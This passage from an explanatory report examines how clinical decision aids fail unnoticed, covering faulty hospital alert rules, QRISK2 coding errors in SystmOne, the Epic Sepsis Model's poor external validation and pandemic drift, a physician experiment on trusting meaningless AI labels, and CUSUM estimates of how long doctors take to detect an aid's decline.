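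Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and 14 had noticed one while using the system themselves. Only nine had found one through ongoing testing, and six through reports on alert performance. These answers cover only faults that somebody discovered, so they probably overstate how well user reports work. A hospital that relies on complaints will mostly hear about extra alerts and may conclude that missing ones are rare.

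*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) is a later collection of nine faults that fit the same pattern, from organisations using several commercial record systems. The faulty rules ignored how a drug enters the body. One told doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, even in patients who used it only as eye drops for dryness. Doctors who rejected the alert left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the organisation corrected the rule. Clinicians' comments also exposed two other unnecessary alerts.

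One alert failure in the collection was discovered by chance. The alert was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who were not taking a drug to help them quit. One such drug, varenicline, has also been sold since 2021 as a nasal spray for dry eyes. The rule counted the spray as a quitting aid, so the alert did not appear for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the error after a Facebook advertisement for the spray prompted them to check.

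### QRISK2: a believable wrong number

A faulty risk calculator can be even harder to notice than a missing reminder, because the doctor still gets an answer. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years from their age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diagnoses such as diabetes and kidney disease. Its developers introduced it in 2008 and have updated it every year since, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*. British family doctors use the result to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. In 2014, England's guidelines lowered the threshold for considering statins from a 20% risk to 10%.

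About 2,600 practices ran QRISK2 inside SystmOne, a patient record system made by TPP. SystmOne filled in the calculator from the diagnosis codes in the patient's record. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were missing from the calculator before it became part of SystmOne. TPP also said that errors in translating between the calculator's and the record's different coding systems made the problem worse. Some of the faults dated from 2009.

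The calculator's formula was sound, but the information going into it was wrong. Suppose a patient has kidney disease but the calculator does not recognise the code for it. It shows no error and gives her the score of an otherwise identical woman with healthy kidneys, perhaps 8% when it should be 12%. A mistranslated code could also make the calculator count a disease that a patient does not have and raise her score.

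A result of 8% doesn't look suspicious. The patient's age and sex are still correct, which helps keep the result believable, and the doctor uses the calculator because she can't work out the risk herself. The online version of QRISK2 also fills in missing test results with values predicted from a patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life*. This is useful when a patient has had no recent cholesterol test, but it also lets a calculator produce a normal-looking score from an incomplete record.

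Doctors could not have detected the error from their patients' later health either. If 100 patients have a true ten-year risk of 12% and the calculator gives them all 9%, then on average twelve will have a heart attack or stroke in that time instead of the predicted nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ten years covered by even the earliest faulty scores had also not passed by 2016.

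Doctors could have checked a score by typing the patient's details into the online calculator, which had no fault. Clearing the fields in SystmOne and filling them in by hand also gave the right answer. But TPP counted only about 100 affected patients per practice over seven years, or roughly 14 a year, so occasional checks on random patients could easily have missed the error.

More recent figures suggest that doctors would seldom have made such a check. The newer QRISK3 was not built into GPs' record systems, so using it meant typing 22 pieces of information into a website. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reports that doctors used it for only 8% of risk scores in 2023/24, although national guidelines recommended it. The other 92% came from QRISK2. Even fewer doctors would probably enter all that information just to confirm a score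 they already had. Manual entry also introduces mistakes, so a doctor who found a discrepancy might have blamed her typing.

Doctors had good reason to trust the calculator, because they were following national guidance when they used it. "It's the tool we've been told to use," William Beeby, a GP representative, told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, when the fault became public.

### From discovery to repair

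David Geddes wrote in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, that TPP identified the coding errors in April 2016. He did not explain what led TPP to them. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, however, GP leaders said that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracies for some months before the end of April, when practices learned the size of the problem and received lists of patients. The first lists went back only to October 2015.

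The calculator remained available until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which also regulates medical software, directed TPP to disable it. The agency said it would examine whether the tool should have stayed active for so long. In the meantime, a general warning was little help to doctors because it did not identify which patients had wrong scores. They had to choose between entering every patient's details by hand and using a calculator that was probably right for any given patient.

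The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients to be low. Scores could be too high or too low, but according to NHS England's letter, tests suggested that the average gap between the original and recalculated scores was small. The main danger was to patients whose scores had crossed a treatment threshold. An error that turns 10.5% into 9.5% may decide whether a patient is offered a statin, while one that turns 4% into 5% makes no difference to treatment. TPP expected a "handful" of patients to need another appointment for this reason, but GP leaders told Pulse that doctors would have to speak to most of the patients on the lists.

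A low risk for each patient can still mean serious harm for some. If statins prevented a quarter of heart attacks and strokes (an assumed figure), a patient with a true ten-year risk of 10.5% who went without a statin would have an extra risk of about 2.6 percentage points. Among 10,000 such patients, that would mean about 260 more heart attacks and strokes. The regulators' statements include no estimate of how many patients missed treatment because of the error, or how many took a statin they did not need.

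Correcting the software could not fully show the effect of the old scores. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a rise from 9% to 13% might come from the repair, from changes in the patient over seven years, or from both. For patients already taking statins, the drug had also lowered the cholesterol reading used in the new score. Geddes's letter suggests telling those who now score below 10% that nobody knows what their score would be without treatment. They could then choose to continue the statin or try stopping it.

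Following up affected patients took much longer than repairing the software, which TPP finished in June 2016. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient whose record they reviewed. Practices had until the end of October 2017, 18 months after TPP identified the errors, to start any treatment patients needed.

### How far this applies to newer aids

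The Brigham's reminders were alert rules and QRISK2 is a statistical formula, so the same version of either tool gives the same result every time for the same record. Wright could therefore confirm the thyroid fault with test patients, and TPP could search millions of records and list the people whose scores needed review. Reconstructing a language model's advice years later would be much harder, because the same question can produce different answers and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that gave them.

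The thyroid reminder also failed in a way typical of rules, because it did not link code 7099 to amiodarone. A language model that reads "amiodarone" in a doctor's note doesn't need the code, but a model may instead get its information from a medication list that other software has compiled from codes. If a drug is missing from that list, the model can write a fluent assessment as if the patient did not take it, much as QRISK2 calculated a patient's risk as if the patient did not have a disease.

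After SystmOne was repaired, QRISK2 could still miss information in patients' records. In January 2018, Cegedim Healthcare's *QRISK2 and Local Templates* told users of another record system about a new NHS England safety notice. Staff somewhere had been entering patients' details through a locally designed form whose codes QRISK2 ignored.

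## Sepsis prediction: a widely used model and its late evaluation

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC), as described earlier, was 0.63. The model performed poorly even without the kind of mistakes in surrounding codes that made the thyroid reminder and QRISK2 go wrong.

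Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. But as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains, the symptoms of sepsis are vague, so doctors struggle to tell which patients with an infection can go home and which may need intensive care. A warning a few hours before doctors would have noticed the condition could be very valuable.

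### How the score reached nurses and doctors

Epic Systems makes the patient record software that more than half of US hospitals use, and it released the sepsis model as part of that software in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression that gives a weight to each item from the record, such as an order for antibiotics, and combines the weights into a score from 0 to 100.

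The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout a patient's stay. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, nurses or doctors get an alert.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by the time of its first independent validation. Until then, hospitals had to rely on AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic's documents and from reports Epic produced with some customers.

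### Two-thirds of cases missed

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

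Doctors would have learned little from most of the correct alerts, because they were already treating those patients. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model would have flagged 38 patients for each one whom an alert might have helped. Those 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis. Some news reports wrongly gave the 7% as the share of septic patients missed by clinicians that the model caught.

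Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

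The objection about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen 6, which is within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 1,709 cases. EHRIntelligence quotes a study in which higher thresholds missed too many patients and made late detection worse. The AUC also covers every threshold, so choosing a different one can't improve it.

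Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. If earlier antibiotics had saved even a few of them, some hospitals might have considered thousands of unnecessary checks worth the trouble. Michigan's result may also be worse than other hospitals' results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

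### A score that partly reflected what doctors already suspected

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, explains why their figures differed from Epic's. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

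Suppose a doctor examines a feverish, confused patient at noon, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model's next update includes the order, and an alert appears at 12:15. At 1:00, new test results show that the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time the patient met the definition will count the alert as a correct prediction made 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

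Kamran's team analysed 77,582 stays at Michigan to see how much this mattered, progressively excluding later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
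| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so the 5% in the last row means flagged patients were no more likely to have it than anyone else. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the criteria, so the second row includes many predictions that came too late to be useful.

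The model's use of doctors' decisions explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model has less information earlier in a stay, and half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the lack of early data could explain more than half of the decline.

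Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a small emergency department study in which all 21 patients with sepsis received antibiotics. In the median case, the doctor ordered them five minutes before the model's score reached 6.

### The shutdown of April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, write that the change in patients had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and caused spurious alerts. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided to switch the model off.

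In a hypothetical example of this kind of drift, 100 patients in a hospital have a fever before the pandemic and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis, so the model learns to give fever a large weight. The hospital then admits 200 people with COVID-19 who have a fever but no bacterial infection. There are still 30 cases of bacterial sepsis, but 300 patients now have a fever, so the risk for a patient with a fever falls from 30% to 10%. The model still gives fever the same weight and starts raising alerts for the new patients.

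In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the surge in alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before their first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

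Part of this increase has a harmless explanation. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The cancellations do not explain the other 410 alerts a day, which were new.

The researchers did not check whether the new alerts were accurate. Some may have been, because many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. But even an accurate alert could be unhelpful if it prompted staff to treat a patient for a bacterial infection when the illness was viral.

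The pandemic did not disrupt every sepsis model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models on records from two German hospitals and found no surge in alerts and no significant change in AUC, although the predicted risks matched the actual rates of sepsis less closely. Before training the models, the researchers removed information that typically enters the record after doctors suspect sepsis, which may have made the models more stable. The study used stored records instead of live alerts, and some of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a software vendor.

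### Weeks to notice extra alerts, years to notice missed cases

Singh recalls in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Michigan's nurses reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

The missed cases took much longer to discover. Michigan was calculating scores by October 2018, and the study that counted the 1,709 missed patients appeared in June 2021, two years and eight months later. The researchers must have known their results somewhat earlier, but nothing on the wards would have revealed the problem. As with the faulty reminders in Boston, extra alerts bothered staff but missing ones did not. To find the missed cases, researchers had to apply a definition of sepsis to every hospital stay and compare the results with the stored scores.

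Gradual drift is even harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive-care model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Even the extra false alarms could seem normal to staff if they increased slowly over almost a decade.

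Publishing the missed cases did not lead to a quick replacement either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shutdown was temporary and that Michigan used the original model for live alerts until it introduced a new version in late 2024. The new version came more than three years after the first independent validation. Keeping the original model may have been defensible, because guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis and a weak screening tool can still catch some cases.

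### Models that change the outcomes they predict

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent patients. In *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022) simulated a pandemic and found that retraining raised a sepsis model's AUC from 0.811 to 0.868. But retraining helps only if the new data record the outcomes properly. When the researchers changed the definition of sepsis partway through and mixed old and new labels, the retrained model usually did worse than the one they had not retrained. All the researchers worked for Dascena, a company that develops such models.

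A successful model can also corrupt its own training data. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis under ordinary care. Because of the alerts, doctors treat these patients sooner, and only 15 develop sepsis. The earlier treatment prevents 25 cases, but the model's record will show 85 apparent false alarms instead of 60.

If the hospital then retrains the model on these patients, it will associate their symptoms with a 15% risk, although the risk without an alert is still 40%. The new model may give similar patients lower scores, and doctors may then treat them later. To catch the same share of dangerous cases, the hospital would have to lower its threshold and flag more people who are in no danger.

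A 2023 simulation tested this effect with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes three scenarios with models that predicted death or acute kidney injury, not sepsis.

In the first, the researchers put a model that predicts death into use and retrained it once. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to avoid flagging patients who are not in danger. In the second, a model that predicts kidney injury had already been in use when they created a new model to predict death, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Doctors had acted on the kidney warnings, which changed the records the new model learned from. In the third, the two models ran at the same time, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

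The wide ranges are a reason not to apply any one figure to a real hospital. The damage also depends on how much the alerts improve care, since a model that doctors ignore changes few outcomes. The original Epic model probably did little damage of this kind, because doctors had often acted before it raised an alert. The Michigan researchers avoided most of the problem in their first test by leaving out stays in which the score could have triggered a live alert. The simulation's researchers recommend recording when a prediction influences a clinician's decision, to separate the model's effect from its errors.

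Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A common research definition counts a patient as having sepsis if the record shows organ dysfunction plus a culture and antibiotics. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis. The patient now meets the definition, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

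### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the original and new versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adapted the new version to their own patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set thresholds so that each version would catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

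The new version also seems to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

These results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance, because it was already producing live alerts that could have prompted the orders used to help define sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not rise after its introduction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the original model had already been prompting orders. The comparison also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the new version can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

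In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by testing the new version while it ran silently at three hospitals near Boston. Their preprint covers 31,951 stays and uses Epic's general version, not adapted to local patients.

The researchers calculated the model's accuracy in two ways. The usual method uses each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every correct one. The second method tested, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. It gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one.

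The second method is closer to what a nurse faces, because she has to judge each alert without knowing whether a higher score will come later. It is also stricter than the test in the four-system study, and it left out the first two hours of each stay. In that study, hospitals would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours, so the two sets of results broadly agree on the number of false alarms.

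Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to keep the number manageable, but this can suppress a later alert that matters. If a patient sets off a false alarm at 9 a.m. and the hospital silences further alerts for eight hours, staff will get no warning when she deteriorates at 3 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

### Alerts that clinicians have reason to ignore

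Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after too many false or unhelpful ones. The validations of Epic's model show why alert fatigue is likely, but they did not record how clinicians responded to alerts, so they can't show how often staff ignored them. Even a record of dismissed alerts would be hard to interpret, because it could include alerts that doctors safely dismissed after ordering antibiotics as well as ones that tired doctors dismissed without looking, possibly neglecting a patient.

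Michigan's figures suggest that a reasonable person might quickly learn to discount the original model. A nurse who assumed that every alert was false would have been right seven times out of eight. After dozens of alerts about patients who did not have sepsis or were already on antibiotics, she might also ignore a correct alert about a patient whom nobody had treated. That would be under-reliance, even though her low opinion of the model would be justified.

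Hospitals, however, relied too much on the model when they adopted it because of its vendor's accuracy figures. A hospital could therefore be overconfident about its sepsis screening while its nurses paid little attention to the alerts. If managers counted the model as a safeguard, they might also see less need for another way to find the patients it missed.

The new version produces too many false alarms for staff to treat each alert as an emergency, but it may work better for choosing patients to watch more closely. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to assess four to eight alerts to find each case of sepsis over a whole hospital stay, far fewer than to find each case in the next few hours. They suggest using the score to put patients on a watch list, and having a bedside nurse or staff in a team meeting decide which of them need treatment.

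## Why a single doctor rarely notices that an aid is wrong

Nobody working on Michigan's wards could have counted the patients that the sepsis model missed. But a doctor sees what happens to some of her own patients, and could in principle learn from their outcomes that an aid is giving bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors do this. Bad advice was much easier to notice in their study than in a clinic, because the doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately and the AI's advice was worthless throughout.

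### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

In two online experiments, physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

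The labels were unrelated to how patients responded. In one experiment, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, so the right rating was 50. In the other, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was zero.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
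| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label, and after 60 outcomes they still believed it worked better for those patients. Their ratings were almost the same in both experiments, although only one of the two drugs was useful. For "highly sensitive" patients, the ratings were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often untreated patients did.

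Believing the labels would have harmed patients even when the drug worked. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with 3 of the other patients. Going untreated lowered the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points for each of those ten extra patients, or about five fewer recoveries per physician.

### How following the labels hides the evidence

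To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A doctor who follows the labels leaves very few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so has almost no one to compare the treated ones with. In the experiment with the effective drug, the average doctor had three untreated "highly sensitive" patients, and it would not have been surprising if none or two of them had recovered.

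Following the labels can also produce the difference they predict. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. This gap arises only because the physician gave a drug that works to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. A physician who remembers only that those patients did better will conclude that the AI was right.

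When the drug did nothing, about 21 patients recovered in each group whatever the physician did. But the physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug and only 8 "lowly sensitive" ones. Each of those recoveries looked like a success for the drug. The recoveries that showed it was useless were among the untreated patients, where there was no treatment to credit. Psychologists call the resulting false belief an illusion of causality, which is strongest when people use a treatment often and most patients would recover anyway.

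The ratings fit this account. Physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients rated it as more effective for those patients, with correlations of 0.40 for the effective drug and 0.57 for the useless one. The link was weaker for "highly sensitive" patients and was not statistically significant when the drug worked. These correlations don't prove the mechanism, because physicians who already believed in the drug may have used it more.

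If a physician had withheld the effective drug from five more patients to get better evidence, two or three fewer patients would have recovered. A real doctor who believes a treatment works has a good reason not to run that test.

### Bias, or reasonable deference

With only sixty patients, even an unbiased physician could have misjudged the drug by chance. Given the numbers treated and untreated in the second experiment, a typical chance error would be 17 to 20 points. Since the scale had no negative ratings, unbiased physicians would have averaged about 7 or 8 instead of zero. The actual averages of 47.2 and 67.6 are much too high for chance to explain.

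A stronger objection is that the physicians were right to trust the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these usually rest on far more than 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, but argue that the recoveries should at least have influenced the ratings. The drug's ineffectiveness supports their argument, because even a physician who trusted the AI about which patients would respond better had no reason to ignore the recoveries of untreated patients.

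The experiments had no group without labels, so they can't show how highly physicians would have rated the useless drug on their own. People often overrate useless treatments even without AI, and the researchers chose a high recovery rate partly because it encourages this. The two groups of patients differed only in their labels, so the labels explain the 20-point difference between the ratings, but they may not explain why both ratings were so far above zero.

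The researchers recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on them to report their own profession. The patients also had no medical history or test results, which might give a doctor in a clinic grounds to doubt the label. The results therefore give reason to doubt that doctors reliably learn from outcomes, but they don't measure how often doctors fail to. The same team had earlier found this pattern among members of the public in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, so medical training doesn't seem to prevent it.

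### How long an unbiased doctor would need

Even a doctor who weighed every outcome correctly would be slow to notice a modest decline in an aid's accuracy. Suppose an aid's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the doctor keeps a running score of its errors using a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals often use such tests to follow surgeons' results.

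The score *S* starts at zero and changes only when the doctor learns the truth about a patient, which makes it a verified case. With *p*₀ = 0.05 for the old error rate and *p*₁ = 0.10 for the new one, each verified case adds

- ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln 2 = 0.693 if the aid was wrong, or
- ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 if it was right.

If the score would fall below zero, the doctor resets it to zero. When the score reaches a threshold *h* (here 5), she concludes that the aid has got worse.

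An error is twice as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so it adds the logarithm of 2. A single error is therefore weak evidence that the aid has deteriorated. A doctor who thought there was a 10% chance of this should raise that estimate to only 18% after seeing one mistake.

Once the aid has deteriorated, the score rises on average by

*K* = 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207

per verified case. Statisticians call *K* the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much an average case helps to tell the new error rate from the old one. Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007), in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model*, give a result that leads to a formula for the expected delay:

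delay ≈ (*h* − 1 + e^−*h*)/*K* = (5 − 1 + 0.007)/0.0207 ≈ 194 verified cases.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives a rougher formula, *h*/*K*, which yields 242 cases. The results differ because the score can't go below zero, so a long run of correct advice leaves no deficit for later errors to make up. The term e^−*h* hardly matters at this threshold.

The figure of 194 cases is an average, and any one doctor could easily need half or twice as many. The true average is slightly higher because each error makes the score jump by 0.693, usually past the threshold rather than exactly to it, and the formula ignores this overshoot. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) describes how ignoring overshoot distorts estimates of the time between false alarms in a related test.

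A doctor who finds out whether the aid was right about one patient every two days would need 388 days, or almost 13 months, to see enough cases to tell that it is unreliable. In that time she would see about 19 errors, compared with 10 from the aid at its best. She could easily put the nine extra errors down to bad luck, especially if she isn't counting them.

A hospital that verifies 25 cases a day would need about eight days to notice that an aid is wrong. Fifty doctors who each verify one case every two days already reach that rate together, so the hospital may only need a way to combine their existing results.

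### What makes the decline easier or harder to see

If the doctor lowered her threshold to *h* = 3, she would need about 100 verified cases, or 200 days. But a similar formula suggests that she would raise a false alarm about once every 960 cases while the aid was working well, compared with once every 8,500 cases at *h* = 5. One false alarm in five years may seem acceptable to her. If 200 doctors in a hospital did the same, the people responsible for the aid would get about 40 false reports a year and might stop taking reports seriously.

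If an aid suddenly gave wrong advice in half of all cases, a test designed to detect that change would usually do so in fewer than ten verified cases. Rare errors take longer to detect. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a test that tracks how often babies of first-time mothers have low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition. Even with a sensitive threshold, the test would need 710 deliveries on average to detect a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%, and it would raise a false alarm about once every 1,730 deliveries.

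The number of cases matters just as much when a hospital looks for unusual inputs instead of wrong answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a clinic that collected and labelled 100 abdominal CT images a day. When the share of unusual images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, a CUSUM test flagged the change two days later. This could warn a hospital early, but the aid will not necessarily misread an unusual image.

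A doctor working alone can also track how often she and the aid disagree. In the yes-or-no example at the start, they disagreed in 18.5% of cases while the aid was 95% accurate. If its accuracy fell to 90%, they would disagree in 22%. The same test would need over 1,000 cases to detect such a small change, but she could use every case, even if she never learned who was right. At 20 such questions a day, she would detect the drop after about 52 working days, provided she always recorded her own answer before looking at the aid's.

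### Who learns the outcome, and when

Many doctors can expect fewer than one verified case every two days. How soon they learn whether an aid was right depends on their specialty and on whether its advice led to a test.

An anaesthetist who adjusts a drug on an aid's advice can see the patient's blood pressure respond within minutes. A doctor who removes a growth that software flagged during a colonoscopy usually gets a pathologist's report within days. A radiologist who recalls a woman because an AI marked her mammogram can learn the biopsy result within weeks. But if the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, the woman may not return for a year or more, and another hospital may make the diagnosis. A family doctor who relies on a ten-year risk score such as QRISK2 may never find out whether it was right.

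Even doctors who get quick feedback therefore learn mostly about the aid's false alarms and much less about what it missed. The same happened in the drug experiments, where following the labels left few untreated patients. Missing reminders and wrong risk scores, both among the real faults described earlier, lasted for years.

Treatment can also hide whether the aid was right. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician told interviewers that "we treat a lot of things empirically to cover in case it is pneumonia". If an aid wrongly suggests pneumonia and the patient recovers after antibiotics, the doctor can't tell whether the drug cured an infection or the patient had something else that cleared up by itself. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) deals with the same problem in automated monitoring.

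Doctors often depend on chance to hear about their mistakes. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites a report that doctors learn how their diagnoses turned out by running into a colleague or receiving a malpractice subpoena. A patient harmed by an error may avoid the doctor who made it, so the doctor's remaining patients make the doctor's results look better than they are. Hospitals also perform few autopsies now, so some wrong diagnoses remain undiscovered after a patient dies.

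Most doctors would like more feedback. In *How do general practitioners and specialists value their mutual communication?*, 95% of family doctors and 89% of specialists said they appreciated feedback, but 73% of family doctors and 67% of specialists received it on their actions only once in six months or less. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* also described getting little feedback after their training. One, lacking other ways to get an opinion on clinical judgement, asks the next doctor for comments in the handover email.

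The doctor in the calculation would need 16 years to detect the aid's decline at one verified case a month. A doctor who learns of an error still has to connect it with the aid. An expert interviewed for *Understanding the roles of three academic communities* recalled research showing that hospitals' safety reports often describe harm from a wrong diagnosis without identifying the diagnosis as the cause. A report that doesn't mention the wrong diagnosis is unlikely to mention the software that suggested it.

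### Trust after a visible mistake

An obvious mistake might make a doctor suspicious long before a statistical test would. The experiment with written cases by Choudhury and colleagues, described earlier, gives mixed evidence of this. In one of its two series of cases, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from 5.38 on the fourth recommendation to 3.56 on the fifth, which was the first wrong one.

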